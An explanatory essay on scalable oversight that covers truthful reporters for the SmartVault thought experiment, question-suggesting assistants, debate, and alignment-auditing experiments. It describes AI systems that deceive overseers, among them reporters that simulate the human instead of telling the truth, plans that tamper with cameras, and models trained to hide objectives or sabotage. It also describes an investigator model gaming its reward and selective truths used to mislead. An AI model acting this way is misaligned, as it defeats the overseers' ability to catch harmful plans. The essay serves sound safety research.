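# Letting AI assistants and debaters choose the questions put to a truthful reporter

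## Why honest answers depend on the questions asked

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In a typical case, one AI system, the planner, proposes a plan and predicts its consequences, and a person or group, the overseer, must give a verdict, either accepting or rejecting the plan. The overseer usually knows far less than the planner about what the plan will do. One proposed remedy is a truthful reporter, a system that answers any question with what the planner knows, as far as the question makes sense to a human.

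A truthful reporter would reveal what the planner knows when someone asks. But it only answers the questions it is given, so an overseer who never asks about a harm can receive only true answers and still approve the plan that causes it. Some researchers have therefore proposed that other AI systems help choose the questions, either as assistants that suggest them or as debaters rewarded for exposing a flaw. How much this could help depends on which questions a truthful reporter can be expected to answer and on why overseers fail to ask.

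### The SmartVault

Much of the discussion goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, a camera, and many sensors and actuators. These are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system has a learned predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would record afterwards. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system searches through many candidate sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best. The predictor and the search together make up the planner.

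But some sequences replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. In both cases the predicted footage looks perfect. More cameras would help until a plan defeated those as well, and Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on adding cameras faster than plans could defeat them. They reasoned that if the predictor correctly forecasts footage from a tampered camera, the tampering must be represented somewhere in its computation. They would therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If asked "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the reporter would answer "no", and the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

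Training such a reporter is hard because people can only grade answers in cases they understand. Training on those cases, in the hope that the reporter generalises to harder ones, would give perfect scores to two very different reporters. A direct translator puts the planner's own picture of events into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the footage. Their answers differ when a convincing fake has replaced the diamond: the direct translator reports that the real one is gone, and the human simulator reports that all is well.

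### Why truthfulness has to be assumed

Nobody has a method that reliably produces the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues tried penalising reporters for complexity, computing time and inconsistent answers across similar cases. For each penalty, they found a situation in which training could still favour the human simulator, though they called their argument against the consistency checks far from watertight. Christiano himself put perhaps a 50% chance on a worst-case solution existing.

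Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a theorem that accounts for part of the difficulty. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs linking facts about the environment, the AI system's decisions and its reward. An evaluator scores each answer against its own best guess at the truth. Two conditions then matter:

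- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases, but would make one on at least some case outside them.
- Training is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training cases, so that for all the developers know it could output any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest agent. The proof relies on the fact that rewarding true answers and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour exactly the same behaviour on every training case, so the feedback does not distinguish the two goals. They favour different behaviour when the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's judgements. Even if the engineer gets every training example right, the model may have learnt to predict the engineer's label,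 and the difference appears only with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make errors in training. If their errors follow a pattern that the agent can learn, then, given some technical conditions on the environment, every optimal agent is dishonest, because copying the errors gets more reward.

The theorem establishes that a perfect record on gradable questions doesn't prove that a reporter is truthful, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. It also leaves room for methods that distinguish between equally capable agents, for instance by examining a network's internals as well as its answers. And it assumes that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch of concepts that worried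 Christiano and colleagues most.

Two proposals from other groups try to avoid this problem, but neither is guaranteed to work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing human approval from the training signal entirely. Its predictor approximates the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would assign given a fixed body of data. Most texts enter that data as records that somebody made a claim, which keeps the fact that a claim was made separate from whether it is true. The step that sorts texts this way is so far only a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that once deployed it will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

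Assuming a truthful reporter is still worthwhile because it separates two problems that are easy to confuse. If a plan goes wrong even though every answer was true, better honesty training would not have helped. Friedl and colleagues would call such a reporter "honest", because it passes on what the planner believes, but not necessarily "truthful", which in their stricter sense means always being right. If the planner is mistaken, the reporter will be too.

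### Which questions the reporter has to answer

Christiano and colleagues ask for less than full disclosure. Their "narrow elicitation" covers questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. They care most about questions of why the overseer sees what they see. If the camera shows healthy, contented people, is that because the people are healthy and contented, or because the camera points at a moving picture, at actors, or at people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers? The reporter has to let the overseer know that the ordinary explanation is false, but it does not have to describe the strange alternative.

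The tradeoff is a large gap in what narrow elicitation covers. Important events may happen that people can't understand and have no way to ask about. The reporter can attribute such events to chance, or to something the overseer can't understand.

They also exclude the question "How good are the consequences of action A?", which would make all the others unnecessary. Judging a distant future may take facts that a narrow reporter cannot explain and concepts that people do not yet have. They give the example of whether some alien form of life has moral value. An overseer therefore has to break a general worry into concrete factual questions.

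Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers might be enough anyway, because people can judge whether they will be safe and well over the next day and leave harder questions to their future, wiser selves. In their example, someone compares a tomorrow in which the AI system locks the door with one in which it does not, and prefers the one in which they get fed to the one in which they miss a meal. This works if the person thinks to check for the meal. Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that machine help in finding the important considerations, such as a debate between two AI systems, would be much better than leaving the questions to people alone.

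### A vault full of gas

Suppose the planner proposes to protect the diamond by filling the vault with argon, an inert gas. The owner asks whether the diamond will stay on its pedestal and whether the camera will show what is really in the room. The reporter truthfully answers yes to both, and the owner approves the plan. But argon has no colour or smell, and the urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide, so a guard who walked in would get little warning before passing out and suffocating. The planner knows this. If the owner had asked whether a person could breathe in the vault, the reporter would have said no.

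The planner can arrive at this plan without intending harm, because it searches for whatever does best on the points the owner checks, and a room that nobody can breathe in is secure against thieves. The lack of breathable air that protects the diamond also kills the guard, so a more thorough search for secure plans is more likely to find one that causes this harm. For harms of this sort, it would be too optimistic to treat a plan's unexamined side effects as random.

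A broader question might not have saved the guard either. If the owner asks, "Will anyone get hurt?" and the planner predicts that nobody will enter the vault during its forecast period, the truthful answer is "no", even though the room would still be lethal to anyone who entered the following spring. The owner would need to ask what would happen to a person who walked in, which requires having already thought of that possibility.

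### Three kinds of unknown unknown

An unknown unknown here is something that matters to the verdict and that the overseer does not know they are missing. The argon is one kind, an unasked question. The owner understands air, breathing and guards, so a single prompt from anyone would be enough to make them ask, and they would care about the answer at once. An owner who had worked with compressed gases would probably ask without a prompt, so whether a harm counts as an unasked question depends on the overseer as well as the plan.

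A harder kind is the inexpressible harm, which the planner can foresee but the overseer's present concepts give no way to ask about. For example, a plan might involve building tiny machines that the overseer has no idea could exist. In the overseer's concepts, people seem to be in charge, but the machines could overpower them, and computers made from the machines are steering events. When the overseer asks "Are we in control?", the reporter has to translate what the planner knows into concepts that don't include the machines, so it may answer "yes". Readers do have the concept of a tiny machine, so the machines here stand in for whatever an overseer's view of the world leaves out. Christiano and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which the overseer believes that flu comes from miasma and the AI system knows about viruses. Narrow elicitation does not require the system to teach the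 overseer about germs.

The line between what can and cannot be expressed to a person is subtle, as an example about a man named Bob, whose brain contains machines of this sort, shows. Alice asks Bob for a random number from one to ten, and the machines cause him to say seven. The reporter may say that the choice was random, since a person expects no further explanation of a random choice. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain works out the answer and makes him say "Paris". The reporter may not say that Bob answered because he learnt it at school, since Alice understands learning and remembering and that explanation is false.

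There is a fairly good argument that inexpressible harms matter less than they seem to. An event people cannot describe matters only if it leads to something they can describe and would mind, and they can ask about that. The miasma believer can still ask whether the guests will fall ill. The argument is weaker when the effects are slow or subtle. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen so that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer would not recognise any step along the way as manipulation, and narrow elicitation cannot distinguish this from ordinary chance. They tentatively suggest comparing many futures that seem equally good today. If the viewer ends up loving paperclips only in the future containing that advertisement, there is reason to distrust it. They present this as a best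 guess that needs much more work.

Some harms are unknown to every system involved. Suppose the vault's walls have a new sealant whose vapour damages the lungs over ten years, and no experiment or medical record has yet revealed it. The reporter will truthfully answer that the planner expects no ill effects. Bengio and colleagues define honesty in a way that allows for error, and their safety argument does not cover harms from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Better questions cannot reveal a harm that nobody knows about, but they can reveal gaps in knowledge. For example, "Has anyone tested this sealant on people?" has a clear answer. Beyond that, the remedy is caution. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar view about slight changes to the air that would gradually unsettle people's judgement. An AI system that was unsure of the effects could act conservatively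 and shield people from some of the changes.

### One hundred holes in the camera

Questions often go unasked for reasons other than carelessness. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who runs the SmartVault and tries to fool a human observer. The two are equally able and understand the world in the same way. The camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. The observer studies the footage and the actions, thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that there was no tampering.

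The observer made no foolish mistake. If every vulnerability were equally likely to come to mind, three guesses would have a 3% chance of including number 9, and the observer could be sure only by checking the whole list. Real cases are harder, since the number of things worth considering generally grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues compare the observer's task to recovering a message that someone of identical ability has written and encrypted. The operator can easily turn an idea into a plan, but the observer has to work back from the plan to the idea.

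A truthful reporter removes most of this disadvantage where the diamond is concerned. The owner doesn't need to guess the vulnerability, because every theft ends with the diamond gone. Asking "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" exposes a theft whether it was covered up using number 9, one of the other ninety-nine, or a method nobody has thought of.

Harms outside the stated goal have no such common end point. The owner has to ask separately about a guard's breathing, a neighbour's water supply and the wiring of the building next door, and guarding a diamond gives the owner no reason to think of them. The choice of questions matters most for these harms, and the owner is again guessing, as the observer was, but about outcomes instead of software flaws. An owner could ask sensible questions about fire, flooding and electric shock and still know nothing about the air.

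## Assistants that suggest questions

An AI assistant could do some of this guessing for the owner, and make far more guesses than a person has time for. Christiano and colleagues recommended machine help in their footnote for choosing between two possible futures, but the idea also applies to the vault. They pictured AI systems arguing about what matters, with each system backing up its predictions by questioning the truthful reporter. Nobody would then have to trust an assistant's claims about argon, because the assistant only has to raise the subject and the reporter can settle the facts.

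Their example has two rival systems. A single assistant with no rival is simpler, and most of the difficulties already appear there.

### How the loop works

Suppose the planner has proposed the argon plan and the owner has an assistant. One round would go as follows:

1. The assistant reads the plan, including the full list of actions, and the questions the owner has already asked.
2. It proposes a few more questions, perhaps with a sentence on why each might matter.
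3. The owner puts some of them to the reporter.
4. The reporter answers with what the planner knows.
5. The owner accepts the plan, rejects it, or asks for another round.

In the vault, the assistant might notice that the plan opens a gas valve and suggest asking, "Could a person who walked in breathe normally?" The reporter answers no. The owner can then reject the plan, or ask the planner for a version that vents the gas before the door unlocks and start the loop again.

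The assistant doesn't need to know the answer to the question it suggests. An assistant much less capable than the planner could still save the guard, because it only needs to connect two commonplace facts, that the plan changes the air and that people breathe air. But it does need to word the question well, because "Will anyone get hurt?" would only get the owner another truthful "no".

The reporter can presumably answer thousands of questions in the time it takes the owner to read a few. If the assistant questioned the reporter directly and passed on only the answers that seemed important, the owner would have much less to read, but the assistant could mislead the owner by choosing which truths to show.

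The owner could also skip the assistant and ask the reporter, "What should I be asking about?" A narrow reporter does not have to answer this, because the right answer depends on what the owner cares about and how much. That makes it closer to the excluded question about how good a plan's consequences are than to a question about where the diamond is. An AI system that could answer it well would be doing the assistant's job.

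### Iterated amplification

The loop doesn't specify where the questions come from. Three years before the SmartVault report, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, a training method that includes a procedure for generating questions. To train AI systems on tasks too large for any person to demonstrate or judge, a person breaks each task into smaller ones.

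A person, H, works with an AI system, X. To answer a question, H asks a fixed number of helpful sub-questions, one at a time, has a copy of X answer each, and uses the results to write an answer. H with several copies of X can answer harder questions than X can alone, so X trains on the answers the group produces. At first X answers at random, and H can answer only easy questions without help. X learns to copy H's answers, which H can then use to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of an enormous team of copies of H. If each question is split into five sub-questions through six levels, a single question rests on 15,625 questions at the lowest level.

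Asking H for every sub-question would take too long, so a second model, H′, learns to predict H's choices, including which sub-question H would ask next. H′ is already a kind of assistant that suggests questions. Christiano and his co-authors also say that a sufficiently sophisticated X might take over finding useful sub-questions.

The method suits long plans because the overseer, H, does not have to read everything. In one illustration, H has a hundred-page design document and a question about the largest risks in implementing it. H can look at small parts of the document as needed and divide the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

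But this doesn't necessarily help with the vault. Suppose H starts from "Is this plan acceptable?" and asks whether the diamond is safe, whether the camera is accurate and whether the cost is reasonable. All three answers are good, so H approves. Dividing these questions further would make each check more thorough but wouldn't bring up the air. H could do better by asking, "What could this plan do to people in the building?", which X might divide into who goes in, what they touch and what they breathe. That requires H to think of a broad enough question and X to have practised on questions like it. According to the paper, the training questions have to cover every sub-question that comes up along the way.

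Their experiments used five toy puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. X learnt them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems, but X used about twice as much computation per question. However, a hand-written program played the part of H. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. Because the program always divided the puzzles correctly, it had none of the blind spots that put the guard in danger.

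An overseer with a truthful reporter could use just part of this method. In iterated amplification, X has to learn the facts as well as the questions, and it can learn only what a large team of copies of H could work out. A truthful reporter would provide the planner's knowledge directly, so X would only have to generate the questions.

### Three ways to train the assistant

The simplest approach is to train the assistant to imitate the questions people ask, as H′ does. The assistant would then inherit their blind spots. If no owner in the training data asked about air, nothing in training would lead the assistant to ask about it. Gathering questions from firefighters, gas engineers and doctors as well as owners would help a lot, and an assistant that knew all their questions would probably ask better questions than any one of them. It would still struggle with kinds of plans that none of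 them had seen.

Rare questions are also a problem. If one owner in 500 would think to ask about breathing, an assistant that suggests questions as often as owners ask them would suggest this one about once in 500 tries. A list of 100 suggestions would include it 18% of the time and a list of 1,000 would include it 86% of the time, but the owner would then have to spot it among the 1,000.

Developers could instead reward the assistant whenever its question changes the overseer's verdict. This would reward the breathing question, which turns an acceptance into a rejection, but it would also reward alarming questions in general. Suppose a revised plan makes the vault safe by venting it before anyone can enter. The question "Has this gas ever killed anyone?" would still get a truthful "yes", and a nervous owner might reject the plan. The assistant would earn the same reward for causing this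 false alarm as for saving the guard's life. It would earn nothing for a question that reassured the owner about a good plan they already meant to accept. Rewarding only changes that improve the verdict would fix this, but someone would need to know which plans are harmful. They might know that for training plans, but not for the plans where the overseer most needs help.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what happens when question-writers are rewarded for the effect of their questions. The researchers trained "investigator" models to write prompts that would make another language model produce a chosen piece of text. When the reward depended mainly on whether the text appeared, some investigators mostly learnt to write "repeat after me" followed by the text, and a measure of how varied the prompts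 were fell by more than half. The researchers recovered the variety with further rounds of training that penalised prompts resembling earlier ones. Their investigators had no overseer to persuade, so this isn't a test of the changed-verdict reward, but I would expect the same tendency there, with the assistant learning whichever alarming phrase worked most often and using it on every plan.

A more principled reward is the expected value of the answer, which is how much the answer would improve the overseer's verdict on average. But calculating this average requires probabilities, and the overseer and the assistant may disagree about them.

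### What the breathing question is worth

Suppose accepting a good plan is worth 10 to the owner, accepting a harmful one is worth −100, and rejecting a plan is worth 0. The assistant estimates a 30% chance that the argon would make the vault deadly, a risk the owner has never considered. Assume that nothing else could be wrong with the plan and that the reporter knows whether the argon would make the vault deadly.

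If the owner doesn't ask, they will accept, which the assistant expects to be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. If the owner asks, they will accept in the 70% of cases where the air is fine and reject in the other 30%, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Asking therefore improves the expected result by 30.

The owner expects a reassuring answer, so they believe accepting the plan is worth 10 whether or not they ask. The question is therefore worth 0 to them, and it isn't worth asking if it takes any time.

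An owner who heard and believed the assistant's 30% estimate would reject the plan without asking anything, because 0 is better than −23. For that owner, the question is worth only 7, from the chance that the answer rescues a good plan. So of the 30 points that the assistant expects to add, 23 would come from its estimate alone and 7 from the reporter's answer.

| Whose beliefs | Chance the gas is deadly | Verdict without asking | Value without asking | Value after asking | Worth of the question |
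|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who has not thought of the gas | 0% | Accept | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Assistant, expecting the owner to accept | 30% | Accept | −23 | 7 | 30 |
| Owner who adopts the assistant's estimate | 30% | Reject | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If developers calculate the reward from the owner's beliefs, the assistant gets nothing for raising a danger the owner has never considered. It would do best by asking about things that already worry the owner, which are where the owner needs the least help. If they calculate it from the assistant's beliefs, the assistant earns a fair reward for the breathing question, but it can also increase its reward by exaggerating, since claiming a 30% chance of disaster makes any question look valuable.

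The reporter's answers provide a partial check on exaggeration. Of the questions that the assistant gives a 30% chance of a worrying answer, about three in ten should get one, and developers could penalise an assistant whose estimates don't match the answers. This works only for questions that someone asks, so it wouldn't penalise an assistant that never mentions the air. Developers could instead let the owner decide, after hearing the answer, how much the question helped. That brings back the problem with changed verdicts, because an owner who has just been frightened by a harmless plan would give the question the highest score.

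The scheme therefore helps only if the overseer defers to the assistant's estimate of what matters. With one suggestion, a little deference is enough. An owner who reads the breathing question and thinks there might be a 1% chance of a problem would value the question at 1 point by the same arithmetic, which probably justifies the few seconds it takes to ask. With 1,000 suggestions and time for ten, the owner has to rely on the assistant's ranking, and the question that would reveal the danger from the gas could be eleventh. Relying on the ranking takes less deference than believing the assistant about the facts, since a bad ranking can't make the reporter say anything false. But a bad ranking can leave the owner as unaware of the danger as before.

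### AI systems that question other models

The closest thing to a measurement of this skill comes from alignment auditing, in which researchers, or AI systems working for them, examine a model for hidden or unwanted tendencies. An auditing agent chooses its own questions, as the assistant would. But the models it examines are not truthful reporters, and in several experiments researchers trained them not to admit what they were hiding. An agent that fails may therefore have asked the wrong questions, or asked good ones and got false answers. The agents also usually know that there is something to find, which gives them an advantage over the vault's owner.

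Agents do well when someone tells them what to look for. In Li and colleagues' tests on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the Transluce investigators received a description of each behaviour in advance. With 25 attempts at each, they drew out 85% of a set of common misconceptions and 81% of a set of disturbed behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. These rates are high, but they measure only how well the investigators worked out how to ask, since they did not have to decide what to ask about.

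Finding an unspecified problem is harder. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams of people who didn't know the goal investigate it. Later that year, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. The investigator found the goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would succeed at least once about 43% of the time, so extra attempts could account for the whole gain.

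Anthropic built two other agents alongside the investigator. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified, and in 88% of runs its tests separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for any worrying behaviour, and it found seven of ten that researchers had implanted. A person then had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. The three agents' success rates come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that it's easier to test for a known problem than to think of an unknown one. The researchers caution that they used the hidden-goal challenge while developing the investigator, which may have inflated its score, and that implanted behaviours may not resemble those that arise naturally.

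The most widely applicable of these tools, Anthropic's open-source *Petri* (2025), still relies on people to write "seed instructions", which are short descriptions of scenarios to test. An auditor model acts out each scenario with the model being tested, adapting to its replies and going back to try a different approach when it gets stuck. A judge model then scores the conversations so that researchers know which to read. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The scores can be used to compare models, but they don't measure how many problems Petri missed.

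Anthropic found that the models available in late 2025 weren't particularly good at inventing strategies from scratch, though they could turn one seed into many similar ones. In the vault example, an auditor like this could produce fifty versions of a question about theft, but it might need a person to suggest asking about the air. Early versions also asked leading questions. In a test of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so the test measured whether the model would take a hint. Newer models may have better ideas, but seeds still shape what Petri looks for, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios.

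### Does a wider range of questions help?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence on this in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models by giving a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and training it not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

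With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added three techniques for getting around a model's guarded replies:

- writing the first words of the model's answer for it;
- having the model write the user's next message;
- having it continue plain text outside any conversation.

When the investigator had to write its own inputs for these techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than before. When a second model wrote a varied set of inputs and returned all the results at once, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Since the techniques were the same, the improvement came from the help with questions.

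Some of that improvement may come from quantity rather than variety, because the second model supplied many inputs at once, while investigators working alone often used a technique only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. The gains were also concentrated in models that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. They were modest in models that had learnt from example conversations, and stronger training against confession largely removed them. This limitation matters less for the loop, since a truthful reporter would not hide anything.

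Variety within a narrow subject did not help. The researchers also gave the investigator the 50 most notable Petri conversations for each model, from 106 seeds mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. Its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It found models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but found an animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs instead of 60. The Petri conversations seem to have directed its attention towards some problems and away from others. An assistant with a narrow range of suggestions could do the same to an overseer.

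One of the hidden behaviours shows how an investigator can miss a useful question. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. An investigator that never claimed to work at Anthropic saw nothing unusual. When the second model got one of these models to write messages in the role of a user, some began by introducing the writer as an Anthropic researcher. The investigator sent similar messages back, got enthusiastic replies and worked out the behaviour, so the useful question came from the model under examination. In the vault, an assistant could try something similar by having the planner predict what experts would ask about its plan.

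Better questions don't guarantee that anyone will understand the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as an unimportant quirk, or followed false leads. One technique, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models sometimes appeared to have problems they didn't have. This technique is quite different from a truthful reporter, but the result shows that trying to make a model honest can produce false alarms.

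Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well auditors can reach a verdict from models' answers. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade an audit, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The automated auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, while the automated report exposed only one saboteur.

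Petri's summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the system left it out when it condensed thousands of them into one report. The average scores also hid it, because even the harmless models behaved erratically. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. These saboteurs were unusually easy to catch, and the experiment involved only one auditor and five models. Still, any overseer who lets an assistant ask thousands of questions and reads only its summary runs the same risk. The reporter could disclose that nobody can breathe in the vault, and the owner could approve the plan without ever seeing that answer.

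## Debaters rewarded for finding a flaw

An AI auditor can ask thousands of questions, and an overseer who reads only a summary can miss an important answer. Debate lets two AI systems with opposite interests choose what the overseer reads. When they debate a plan, the critic is rewarded if the overseer rejects it and the defender is rewarded if the overseer accepts it. So the critic has a reason to bring up the most damaging fact it can find, and the defender has a reason to answer it.

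An assistant rewarded for changing verdicts has the same incentive as the critic but no opponent to rebut it. If it asked the reporter whether argon has ever killed anyone, and the truthful answer scared the owner off a safe plan, no opponent would ask whether the plan clears the gas before anyone can enter.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce themselves, such as a robot doing a backflip. On harder tasks, they may miss a flaw in an answer, so another system has to point it out. But they may also miss a mistake in that objection, so the game also needs a reply to the objection, and a reply to that reply.

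The simplest version goes as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question, such as "Should the owner accept this plan?"
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won. The instruction to the judge might be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

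Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Because judging takes so much human time, they could also train a model to predict the judge's decisions and use its predictions to settle most debates.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the moves with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Alaska looks better. Then Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when a debater believes that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence is a poor signal to stop, because the judge could have felt certain after any of these statements.

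A debater also can't abandon its argument for a new one. If Alice responded to Bali by saying "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, because she would have conceded that Alaska wasn't the best answer. The rule is meant for fully trained debaters, who should open with their best argument. It would be odd in a conversation between people, who learn from each other as they talk.

This rule is harsh on a critic, since a plan can have several possible flaws and any fatal one is enough to reject it. Suppose a critic suspects that the argon is dangerous and that the plan will contaminate a neighbour's water, and has a 60% chance of proving each. In a single debate it must choose one, so its chance of success is 60%. Two separate debates would expose at least one flaw 84% of the time, if the chances are independent, but would also give the critic two chances to win with a false alarm.

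The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training will find something close to this strategy. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

After training, the developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer without holding a debate, because the system has learnt to give answers that would win one. The vault's owner would then get only "reject" and have to trust it. An owner who wants to know why would still need to run the debate, and this use of debate is the one that matters for choosing questions.

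### Settling the facts with the reporter

Irving and colleagues allow for plans too long to read by letting the debaters show the judge small pieces. A critic might alert the judge to a danger by revealing only the line, out of 50,000, that opens a gas valve. This works only if the piece is genuine. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

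Most facts about the vault are like that coin, because they concern a future the planner has predicted and nobody has seen. If the critic says a person in the vault would suffocate and the defender says the air will be fine, the owner may have no way to tell who is right.

A truthful reporter can reveal the coin. Christiano and colleagues' footnote imagines a debate in which each AI system ultimately justifies its predictions by questioning the planner through the reporter. The footnote gives no rules, but those of Irving and colleagues are easy to adapt. Each debater's move becomes a question to the reporter, and the owner sees both the question and the answer.

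A debater gains nothing by lying about the planner's predictions, because its rival can refute the lie by asking the reporter one question. A debater can still mislead by choosing which truths to show, as an assistant working alone could, but in a debate the rival can ask the reporter about whatever was left out.

### One question is enough

A plan is acceptable only if no question would expose a fatal flaw. To confirm this directly, the owner would have to go through every question that might matter, but one question is enough to show that a plan is unacceptable. The critic could privately put a million questions to the reporter, find one with an alarming answer, and show it to the owner, who can check it in seconds.

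Few answers are enough on their own to reject a plan, though, because the defender may have a reply. The full condition for rejecting a plan is that some opening question, followed by the right further question after each reply, leads the owner to reject the plan whatever the defender says.

In the vault example, the owner has heard that the diamond will stay put and that the camera is accurate, and is about to accept the plan. The critic asks whether a person could breathe inside, and the reporter answers no. If the debate ended there, the owner would reject the plan.

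The defender asks, "While the system is running normally, can the door open before the gas has cleared?" The reporter answers no again. The plan now looks acceptable, since people use ovens even though no one can breathe in a sealed one. The critic then asks what happens in a power cut. The reporter answers that the door unlocks and the fans that clear the gas stop.

The defender can now look for another reply. If a backup battery would keep the fans and the lock running for eight hours, and the gas would clear in one, the defender would win the debate by asking about the battery. If there is no battery and the defender has no other reply, it resigns and the owner rejects the plan.

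Every answer in this debate was true, and the owner's view of the plan changed three times. The defender's question shows how a true answer can mislead. The defender asked about normal operation because the answer to whether the door could ever open would have been "yes". The owner might not have noticed the qualification, but the critic had a reason to look for what it excluded.

A good critic would also have worked out the defender's likely replies before asking its first question. If there had been a battery, the critic would have lost by raising the issue of air, because the rules forbid changing the argument. It would have done better to start with a different flaw, if the plan had one.

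### Why a short debate can settle a large question

If debaters can choose from 20 moves at each turn, a six-turn debate has 64 million possible courses. Whether the plan is acceptable depends in principle on all of them, but the owner sees only one. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where nobody can examine every possible game. A novice who can't evaluate the individual moves of two professionals can still count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about who played better.

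They make the comparison precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In their model, a computer program replaces the judge. The program has to be quick, meaning that the time it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. The debaters, by contrast, have unlimited computing power. The more turns the debaters get, the harder the questions that the same quick judge can settle:

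| What the judge receives | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems | In the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | The judge's own check succeeds | P | The owner spots the danger unaided |
| One message | Some message convinces the judge | NP | One question exposes the flaw |
| A message and a reply | Some message survives every possible reply | Σ₂P | The critic's question defeats every defence |
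| Many alternating messages | One side can always answer the other | PSPACE | A full debate |

NP contains the problems where a "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. A large sudoku is the usual example, since it can take ages to fill in but is easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a game of Go with a fixed number of turns is one of them. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE contains problems far beyond NP. Irving and colleagues show that, for any problem in PSPACE, a debate with a suitable quick judge gives the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

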